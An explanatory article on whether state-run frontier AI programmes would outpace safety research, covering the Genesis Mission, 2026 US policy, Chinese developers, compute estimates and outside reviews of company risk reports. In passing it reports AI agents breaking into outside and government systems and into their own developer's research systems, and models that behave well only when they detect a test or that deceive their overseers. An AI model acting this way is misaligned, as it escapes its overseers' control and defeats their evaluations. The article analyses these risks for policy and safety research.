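# Safety risks of government-run AI development programmes

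## What is a government-run AI programme, and does one exist yet?

A government-run AI programme is one in which a state owns or directs the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), including what to train, when and for what purpose. Private companies build those systems today, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Since about 2024, some researchers, officials and advisers have predicted or urged that a government take over the work. Many of them compare such a programme to the Manhattan Project, the secret US effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Others fear that it would develop AI faster than anyone learns how to make it safe, feed an international race, put too much power in too few hands, or keep warning signs secret.

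Both camps mean AI far more capable than an ordinary office tool. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The technical worry about both is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable but poorly aligned system could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

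A state that wants to control AI needs to control compute and model weights. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Frontier training takes place in data centres that cost billions of dollars and need enormous amounts of electricity, so a government can find, ration or guard the compute. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a person could carry the copy out of the building.

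An AI programme is government-run if the government makes the decisions about development. A treasury that buys a tenth of an AI company and leaves the managers alone does not run a programme. A defence ministry does run one if it decides by contract which model a company trains next and what the model is for, even if it owns no shares in the company.

### How far state control can go

Short of taking over AI companies, a government can influence them in many ways, which differ mainly in how early they apply in a model's development.

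Reporting rules place the smallest burden on companies. Officials learn that a powerful model is coming, but the rules don't give them power to stop it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Early access lets officials test a model themselves before its public release, for example to see whether it can break into computer networks. The value of the test depends on when it takes place and what happens if the model fails. Companies often use a new model within their own organisation first, which is called internal deployment. This can begin well before release, so an agency that gets access a few weeks before the public may be testing a model the company is already using.

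A government can also set conditions on release. It could demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It could restrict who may buy the model, or tell the company how well to guard the weights. Other conditions apply during training, such as a pause threshold, which is a capability or risk level, set in advance, at which development must stop until the developer has met certain conditions. A government that enforced one would have a veto over development but no say in what the company wanted to build. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought something similar that month, asking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

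The relationship is different in classified joint development, where a company and a government agency build a system together under secrecy rules. The state is the customer and decides what the system is for. Military aviation has worked this way for decades. Boeing builds warplanes to government order, but it is owned by private shareholders and also sells airliners on the open market.

Owning shares in a company often gives a government less control than a contract would. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the company's directors on most matters. Full ownership gives a government more control, because it then appoints the managers and can make the researchers public employees. Ownership is separate from centralization, which means merging a country's or an alliance's frontier AI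 development into one project. A government could own two laboratories and let them compete, or it could use contracts to merge several private ones without owning any.

Some analysts expect the United States to move along this range gradually, through what they call soft nationalization. In this process, the state gains more control over AI companies through rules, contracts and access rights, without taking ownership. The analysts argue that a forced purchase would be difficult because several of the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars, their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their business, and litigation would probably last years. They also argue that the government may be able to get what it wants from AI, such as better cyber defence, new weapons and a lead over China, without also running a chatbot business.

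This argument is weak because it assumes a government with an ordinary level of worry. Officials who believed a rival was months away from superintelligence would care much less about lawsuits and share prices. In September 2008, with the financial system failing, the US government took a stake of nearly 80 per cent in the insurer AIG within days. So people who expect gradual control and people who expect a sudden takeover disagree largely about how frightened a government will become, and how quickly. If rules, contracts and access rights accumulate for long enough, officials may also end up deciding what to train, as they would after a takeover. That would be a government-run programme, whoever owned the company's shares.

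### The Manhattan Project as forecast and as recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a sudden government takeover in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to respond to AI as suddenly as it did to Covid. In February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of national income. He expects each new generation of AI models to persuade more scientists and officials that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations would follow, perhaps of a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery of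 Chinese spies in American AI laboratories might also push the government to act. He predicted that Washington's attitude would change around 2026 or 2027. After that, he expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner thought that the cloud providers, the AI companies and the government would more likely form a joint venture, or that the Defense Department would deal with the laboratories roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he did not rule out something that looked like a nationalized industry. The result would be "functionally a project of the national security state". His forecast is closer to soft nationalization than its reputation suggests, because both leave the companies largely in private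 hands. He adds a merger and a deadline, and the merger would make his version a single national programme.

A few months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), urged Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission reports to Congress and cannot make policy, but it put this recommendation first on a list that otherwise deals with matters like import tariffs and Taiwan. It defined AGI as AI that would equal people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence.

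The commission's proposals were more modest than the comparison suggests. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in the system the US government uses to have its orders filled ahead of others. The commission did not propose any state ownership, and the recommendation has no provision on safety, testing or alignment. It is hard to tell from the text whether the scheme would have amounted to a government-run programme. The state would have been in charge if the contracts specified which systems to build, but if they only paid companies to go faster, the companies would still have decided what to build. Congress has not created the programme.

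### The Genesis Mission

The Manhattan Project comparison did enter federal policy, but for a different project. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared it with the Apollo programme, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). The Department of Energy leads the mission and contributes its 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the wartime bomb project. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

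The mission centres on a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. Trump directed the energy secretary to bring together the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and the federal government's scientific datasets, the largest such collection in the world. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific foundation models, large models that each learn the patterns of a field such as materials or biology. They are also to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of the research, in some cases by running experiments in robotic laboratories.

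The order gave the secretary 60 days to name at least 20 scientific problems, 90 days to list the computers available, 120 days to pick the first datasets and models, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. Trump asked for problems spanning manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum science and semiconductors. The department settled on a list of 26.

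Trump set no budget for Genesis and made it dependent on congressional appropriations, so the department has funded it through rounds of awards. One funding announcement was for $293 million. Scientists at Penn State lead three of the early projects, and the university is a partner in another, Prometheus, in which Idaho National Laboratory applies AI to nuclear energy. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the department added $159 million in second-phase awards and $96 million for early-career researchers in October 2026. The October awards may draw partly on money already announced, so adding these figures together could count some of it twice. The department counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Critics complain that Genesis takes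 its money from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs it, disputed such reports when he spoke to Zhang.

Genesis spreads its money across hundreds of teams working on different scientific problems. The Department of Energy describes the goal as a "national AI-for-science ecosystem". A team that needs a model of a fusion reactor has no reason to build one that can also draft contracts or run a company. A project to build AGI would instead put all its resources into ever larger training runs for one kind of system, able to do almost any intellectual work.

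The sums also differ greatly. Aschenbrenner expected companies to train frontier models on computing clusters worth more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and $293 million would buy about 0.3 per cent of one such cluster. The laboratories already have large supercomputers, which narrows the gap somewhat. Genesis also lets frontier companies keep deciding what to train. They can join as partners, under agreements about data, intellectual property and vetting.

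The department presented the October awards as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science, a phrase that can mislead newcomers. It comes from Trump, who has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The department's phrase does not mean systems that outperform the best experts in nearly every field.

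Genesis does give the US government some of what a frontier programme would need, including computers fit for large-scale training, secure sites and standing agreements with companies. Trump opened the order by describing a race for global dominance in AI, and he listed faster AI development among its purposes, alongside faster science. The order's security rules cover classification, supply chains and cyberattack, and it has no rule on alignment or loss of control. That omission is understandable for a platform that models materials, though it would be a serious gap in one that trained general-purpose systems. A president could issue another order directing the platform to train such systems, but Congress would have to fund the work.

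### Washington and the companies in 2026

The federal government has mostly dealt with the companies that build frontier AI through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order under which companies can choose whether to give the government early access to new models. Officials who examine a model under such an arrangement can warn the company about what they find, but they cannot make it act on the warning.

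The government went well beyond requesting access when it temporarily restricted Fable 5, an Anthropic model. But Anthropic had already decided to build the model and had built it, so the government was reacting to a company's choice. The government can also apply pressure as a customer, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Officials did not take over the planning of Anthropic's next model in either case.

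This loose arrangement came under strain in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI threatened human existence. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. AI companies disclosed new cases in which their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. These events look much like the alarming demonstrations that Aschenbrenner thought would prompt the state to step in, and they happened when he expected, but the response was much milder than he predicted. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord in effect leaves the companies to police themselves. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

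OpenAI's conduct that month is the best evidence that the company, rather than the state, was in charge. It joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, and it decided to pause training of its most capable models. In a government-run programme, the state would have made that decision.

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, lead it. Other members include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and David Sacks, Trump's former lead adviser on AI. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for it, according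 to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

A development programme needs researchers, compute, a budget for both, and someone with the authority to order a training run. The Super Intelligence Force instead has a coordinating role, a list of groups to consult (including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies) and a report to write. It could still matter a great deal, because the people who would have to agree on a national project now sit on one body, and its report on the federal government's responsibilities could recommend anything from reporting duties to a takeover. The atomic bomb effort also started with an advisory committee that achieved little in its first two years. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, and the events of 2026 have neither confirmed nor refuted it.

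Some people have also discussed public equity stakes in AI companies. One attraction is that the public would share in the profits. Intel's example suggests that shares alone would do little to change who directs the research. Shares that came with board seats and a vote on training plans would give the government much more control.

### China's steering of private companies

From outside, China appears to have a set of companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, that receive a great deal of state help, rather than a state programme. Aschenbrenner thought the Communist Party would probably launch a formidable AGI effort of its own once it took notice, and much of the American argument for a national project relies on that expectation.

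The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that leading Chinese developers are carrying heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute. That support lets them charge prices that American rivals struggle to match. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Chinese developers have released many models whose weights anyone can download. But the government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

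The committees are hostile to Chinese AI developers and want American businesses to depend less on their models. Their remark that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" is a judgement about loyalty that would be hard to prove or disprove. Even if everything the committees found is accurate, they describe a state that provides funding, holds some shares and sets goals for how the industry should spread its products abroad. They do not describe officials choosing which model a company trains next.

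The Chinese state already owns shares in some of these developers through state-owned bodies. Its reasons for not taking the companies over completely have to be inferred, but the most likely one is that it has little need to. A Chinese company depends on the authorities for licences, and often for credit and computing power, and since 2023 developers have had to register many public generative AI services before launch. Full ownership might add little to that control, and it could hurt sales abroad. The committees think that Beijing wants foreign customers to come to rely on Chinese models, which those customers choose because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as American ones. A model owned by a ministry would be harder to sell to them. Private investors also absorb some of the losses, and rival companies try out more ideas than a single state laboratory probably would.

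There is also some doubt about whether Chinese models count as frontier AI. The committees put their performance near the frontier and attribute much of the progress to copying, in which developers train on the outputs of American models. The gap in hacking ability has become small. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its makers had withheld from general release as too dangerous five months earlier. If Beijing took direct charge of one of these companies, it would start close behind the leaders.

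### Whether any of these qualifies

No government-run frontier AI programme is publicly known to exist as of December 2026. The US government runs Genesis and sets its purpose, but Genesis builds tools for science and does not compete at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do, choose their own training runs, subject to any access or restraint they have accepted and to occasional interventions like the one over Fable 5.

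China is harder to classify. Setting goals for a company is only slightly different from directing its work, and an official could move from one to the other in a conversation with a chief executive without outsiders knowing. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state sets goals and companies decide how to pursue them.

A secret programme is possible in either country, but one at the frontier is unlikely. It would need data centres and power on a scale that is difficult to hide, and hundreds of leading researchers whose colleagues would notice they had gone. A smaller programme working with copies of the companies' models would be much harder to rule out.

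## Why might such a programme advance faster than safety is understood?

The worry that a state programme would advance faster than safety is understood depends on three claims: state money and powers would produce more capable AI sooner than companies could alone, knowledge of how to make that AI safe would not advance as much, and the people in charge would go ahead anyway. A programme would do no harm through speed if it were slower than the companies it replaced, sped up safety work equally, or stopped and waited for that work to catch up.

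This worry is narrower than the general concern that AI safety research lags behind. Even without government help, companies may build systems that nobody can control. The programme is responsible only for how much it widens the gap between what AI can do and what people understand about it, so the size of this risk depends largely on how much the programme would speed up development.

### How much compute a state could gather

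In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) tried to estimate the speed-up. They imagined the US government starting a project that pools the private sector's AI chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, which would have been $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA reached 0.8 per cent during Apollo, or $244 billion.

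They took the larger budget and assumed three years of spending, with 80 per cent of it going on hardware. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, delivered about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar, and they expected that figure to improve by 30 per cent a year. They doubled it because chips run faster when they train with less precise numbers. Then they assumed one training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), with the chips achieving 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

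0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

As a check, they also projected how much AI hardware American companies would buy from Nvidia anyway. They estimated about $230 billion a year, or the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if one project had all of it. Their main estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time.

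Electricity did not look like the main obstacle. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, but power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Their estimate of the power needed is probably low. At the 2025 rate of 10,200 watts for a server of eight H100s, 27 million chips would draw about 34 gigawatts. Berg and Ho reached 7.4 gigawatts by assuming large yearly gains in efficiency and, it seems, by scaling the power down to match 40 per cent utilization, but a chip that does 40 per cent of its maximum arithmetic still draws much more than 40 per cent of its maximum power.

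They concluded that the project would run about two years ahead of trend, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 500 times the compute of Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, would arrive four and a half years later, in the summer of 2029. The project would get there about 20 months sooner.

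Much of that lead comes from pooling chips that are now split among several companies, because the largest training run can use only one company's share. Berg and Ho estimate that a merger would multiply the compute available to the largest project by 4 to 5, even without new power plants. With compute growing fourfold a year, that equals about 12 to 14 months of growth. The rest of the lead depends on putting nearly every chip into a single run for 100 days. Companies don't do that because they also need chips to serve customers and try out ideas, and a state project would need some for experiments too.

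Getting hardware two years early would bring capabilities forward by less than two years, because models also improve as researchers find better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimated in *Situational Awareness* that algorithms contribute about as much each year as bigger computers do. If so, and if algorithms improve at their usual pace, the early hardware would bring capabilities forward by about one year, and pooling compute alone would do so by about six months. The gain could be larger, because researchers also use compute to test new algorithms.

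### What has changed since the estimate

Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending starting in 2025, and two of those years have passed without a programme. If the fourfold trend has held, the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though outsiders can only estimate the figure because developers seldom publish it. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 would then take a fortyfold increase in a year. In Berg and Ho's formula, spending in 2027 buys only 42 per cent of the total compute, so a government that began now would have to get the rest from chips that companies already own.

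Private companies own many AI data centres. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion in total on capital projects that year, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. Some of that money was for warehouses, ordinary servers and buildings abroad. But even if only half of the total went to AI data centres in the United States, private companies would be spending a larger share of GDP than the Apollo programme did at its peak, and more than twice the Manhattan Project's share.

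This weakens the idea that government funding would speed up AI development. So does Berg and Ho's own check, in which projected private purchases were nearly as large as the Apollo-sized budget. A government that spent another $244 billion would compete with companies for a limited supply of chips, and part of the money would go on higher prices. Berg and Ho mention this effect and a worse possibility. The government might start the project because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and Nvidia could then struggle to supply it.

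A government's legal powers would add more to such a programme than its money. It can force companies to merge, which no company can do, and it can give power plants priority. On these numbers, a merger would put a programme ordered in late 2026 about a year ahead in compute and perhaps half a year ahead in capability. Building power plants faster could add to that lead.

### Why a merged project might be slower

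Half a year is short enough that a clumsy reorganisation could use it up. Two teams with identical chips can progress at very different rates, because progress also depends on thousands of small choices about data, code and which experiments to drop. If officials who don't understand the work made those choices, or added an approval step to each, the merged project could fall behind the companies it replaced.

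The programme would also lose researchers. Many of those at American AI companies were born abroad, a large number of them in China, and some would not get a security clearance. Others would refuse to work for the military, or to move to a secure site on government pay. Those who stayed would spend months combining code and computing systems that rival companies had built.

A merger also reduces the number of approaches tried. Critics of centralization point to nuclear fusion, where researchers tested many reactor designs in the 1950s and 1960s before governments put most of their money into the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine. Practical fusion power still hasn't arrived. Defenders of the tokamak reply that fusion was hard and needed magnets that did not exist yet, so the high cost may have caused the centralization and not the other way round. The Manhattan Project is poor evidence for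 either side. Very few people were working on a bomb before it, so its speed is evidence of what a state can do when it starts something, but weak evidence of what happens when a state merges competitors who are already going as fast as they can.

The strength of this objection depends on what AI progress needs next. One project with all the chips has a large advantage if developers can keep improving models by scaling up a known method, but five laboratories are more likely than one to find a new idea if progress requires one. Berg and Ho also warn that very large training runs need a series of smaller trial runs first, each of which takes time, and they suggest this was partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. More government money cannot remove this delay. A well-run merger would probably speed up development somewhat and a badly run one would probably slow it down, but nobody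 knows in advance which kind a government would produce.

### How an early model widens the gap

If companies, left alone, built a certain very capable system at the end of 2029, and researchers learned how to control it at the end of 2030, people would live with an uncontrolled system for a year. If a state programme built the same system a year earlier, and research on controlling it did not also speed up, they would live with it for two years.

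| | System built | Researchers can control it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | 12 months |
| State programme, safety work unchanged | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | 24 months |
| State programme, safety work six months faster | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 | 18 months |
| State programme, safety work a year faster | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | 12 months |

The gap between capabilities and safety grows by the amount capabilities advance minus the amount safety advances. If safety researchers had started two years ahead, the programme would only have halved their lead, and nobody would have been in danger. The argument therefore holds only if safety is already behind or only just ahead.

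Some safety work would happen sooner without extra effort, because researchers can study a system as soon as it exists. But they also learn from earlier, weaker models, and a programme that jumped to ten times the usual compute would skip some of these models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A large jump gives researchers fewer chances to anticipate such a change.

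### Which safety work can go faster

A government could spend generously on safety. One per cent of an Apollo-sized budget is $2.4 billion a year, which would pay for a lot of researchers and computing time. The government could also use AI agents for safety research, as AI companies have begun to do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rise may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The median researcher used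 $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures cover AI research in general, and most of the tasks probably had little to do with safety. In an earlier report from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI makes the optimistic case that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but adds that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

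There is good evidence that agents can do one kind of alignment work, reducing known faults in a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten such faults to reduce, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores on public safety tests and tried again. The best methods cut the faults without much loss of general ability and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and they did worse than the best agents. The agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas.

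The agents could do this because every fault came with a test that gave a score. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with problems that nobody has a test for, such as supervising an AI on work people can't judge or finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. An agent that makes a mistake on one of those problems can persuade its supervisors that it has succeeded. A superintelligence would raise mostly problems without tests, so agents are quickest at the part of alignment that matters least for a programme trying to build one.

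The parts of a project that agents cannot do limit how much agents can speed it up. For example, a capabilities project and a safety project might each take people 36 months, and agents might work ten times as fast as people on the parts they can do. If agents can do 80 per cent of the capabilities project, it takes 36 × (0.2 + 0.08), or about 10 months. If they can do only half of the safety project, it takes 36 × (0.5 + 0.05), or about 20 months, so it finishes about ten months after the capabilities project. The percentages are invented, and the result would reverse if safety were easier to automate. OpenAI described the same effect in September, when it said it expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

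Some steps in safety research have to happen one after another, whatever the budget. Testing whether a model behaves well over six months of use takes six months, and other researchers can repeat an experiment only after the first team has finished it. Outside review also takes time. Anthropic's August report covered its models up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 14 weeks after that date.

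METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. At that rate, those 14 weeks bring about as much improvement as 27 weeks did before. METR had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

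Capabilities research also involves waiting, for example for the trial runs before a large training run, but managers under pressure to hurry will find safety studies much easier to cut. Skipping the trial runs may cause the large run to fail, which everyone will notice. A model works just as well without the safety study, and the omission may not come to light until something goes wrong.

### How well safety was understood in late 2026

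METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the best outside check on what a leading company can show about its own models. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's interests. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The company supported the new rating with eight claims, including that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

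The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with any confidence. They also doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

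The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reviewers assessed an argument without testing the models, so they found that the models had not been proven aligned, not that they were dangerous.

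They had reason to trust limited ability more than good behaviour, because it is easier to check. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a network can ask it to try. To know whether the model would do so against its developers' wishes, the tester has to find out how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but models can sometimes tell they are being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report. OpenAI addresses the same problem in *How we measure alignment* (2026), which explains what each of its methods can reveal and where each falls short. The methods include fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

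Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a model with good scores may only have learned to do well on the tests. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, describes safety tests that use a fraction of the compute a model gets in real use, and benchmarks on which models now outperform the experts who grade them.

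The behaviour of existing models gives some grounds for optimism. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), judged that most language models were already "pretty well aligned", but he was still very worried about future ones. Both views make sense if alignment gets harder as models become more capable. People who expect it to stay about as hard as it is now have much less reason to fear a fast programme.

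A state programme can't count on its models' limited ability to keep them safe, because it exists to make them more capable. METR's reviewers found Anthropic's models safe enough in July 2026 because of such limits, but that reason stops applying once a model is capable enough, and a programme that gained a year would reach that point a year sooner. That point may be close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found Anthropic's case about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, inadequate, and accepted the conclusion only because other evidence suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question. That kind of evidence is also getting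 weaker, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Whether the people in charge would go ahead anyway

A programme could stop when its builders no longer understood what they were building. Companies under strong commercial pressure have done something similar. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service in which its models trained. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety.

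OpenAI's pause was also narrow. On 7 August the company put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59 per cent. But researchers moved most of that compute to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute freed by a safety rule will go into other research. The people running a state programme would face the same temptation with far more compute, unless somebody decided in advance how to use the idle chips.

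A government could stop the whole national effort with one order, without worrying that a domestic competitor would carry on, and it could use a lead over foreign rivals to slow down. But a president who had asked Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would find it awkward to announce a delay, and the officials running the programme would have staked their careers on it. In 2024, a congressional commission proposed a race to AGI without including any provision on safety, which suggests that at least some of the project's supporters had given little thought to when it should stop.

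Officials could also go ahead without being reckless. In late 2026, a cautious official who asked whether the next model was safe to build would have learned that the risk was probably low, that the reviewers could not be confident about it, and that this assessment rested mostly on capabilities the models still lacked. Officials could reasonably take this as a reason to wait or as permission to continue, but those with a rival to beat and a budget to justify would be much more likely to continue.

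## What changes for safety when a state, not a company, builds the AI?

Any developer that tries to build AGI today, whether a company or a ministry, will train a system it cannot fully explain. Nobody can predict from the training data what goals a large model will end up with, or reliably measure those goals afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this with rocketry in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). SpaceX engineers have laws of physics, detailed simulations and decades of measurements, but their Starship rockets still kept blowing up in tests. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting how training shapes a model's goals.

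Kokotajlo lists several ways this can go wrong. A model may pick up goals that nobody intended, or have the right goals only in conditions like those of its training. Its concept of honesty may differ slightly from its makers'. It may also pursue exactly the goals its makers chose and do damage they didn't foresee. Engineers can notice and repair most of these faults. The dangerous faults lead the system to stop people from noticing them, and once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, one such fault could cause a catastrophe.

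The general worry that safety research is lagging applies as much to a state programme as to a company's. For example, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would fool government evaluators as easily as corporate ones.

State control affects who sees the evidence of a mistake, who can object, who can make the developer stop, and who else gets the model if security fails. If a company and a ministry built the same flawed model, the lack of proof that it is aligned would be equally worrying in both places, but only the ministry would have the added problem of a law that makes it a crime to tell an outside scientist about that lack of proof.

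### Secrecy

A worried researcher at a company can resign and speak publicly, as one did at Anthropic in September 2026. The researcher may face a lawsuit or lose valuable shares, but someone who revealed similar evidence from a classified programme could go to prison. Staff with clearances can take complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress. Those officials would need technical advice, but few people able to give it would have clearances.

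Outside review would also be weaker. Company secrecy is already a problem, since Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review, but Anthropic had a reputation to protect and allowed the review to be published. With a classified model, the agency would choose the reviewers and decide whether anyone else could read their conclusions.

Kokotajlo's argument starts inside a company, where he expected the leaders of an AGI project to hide their best systems for longer as those systems began to automate research. They would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a forced shutdown. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared. During a longer delay, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the newest AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which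 of their warnings to take seriously.

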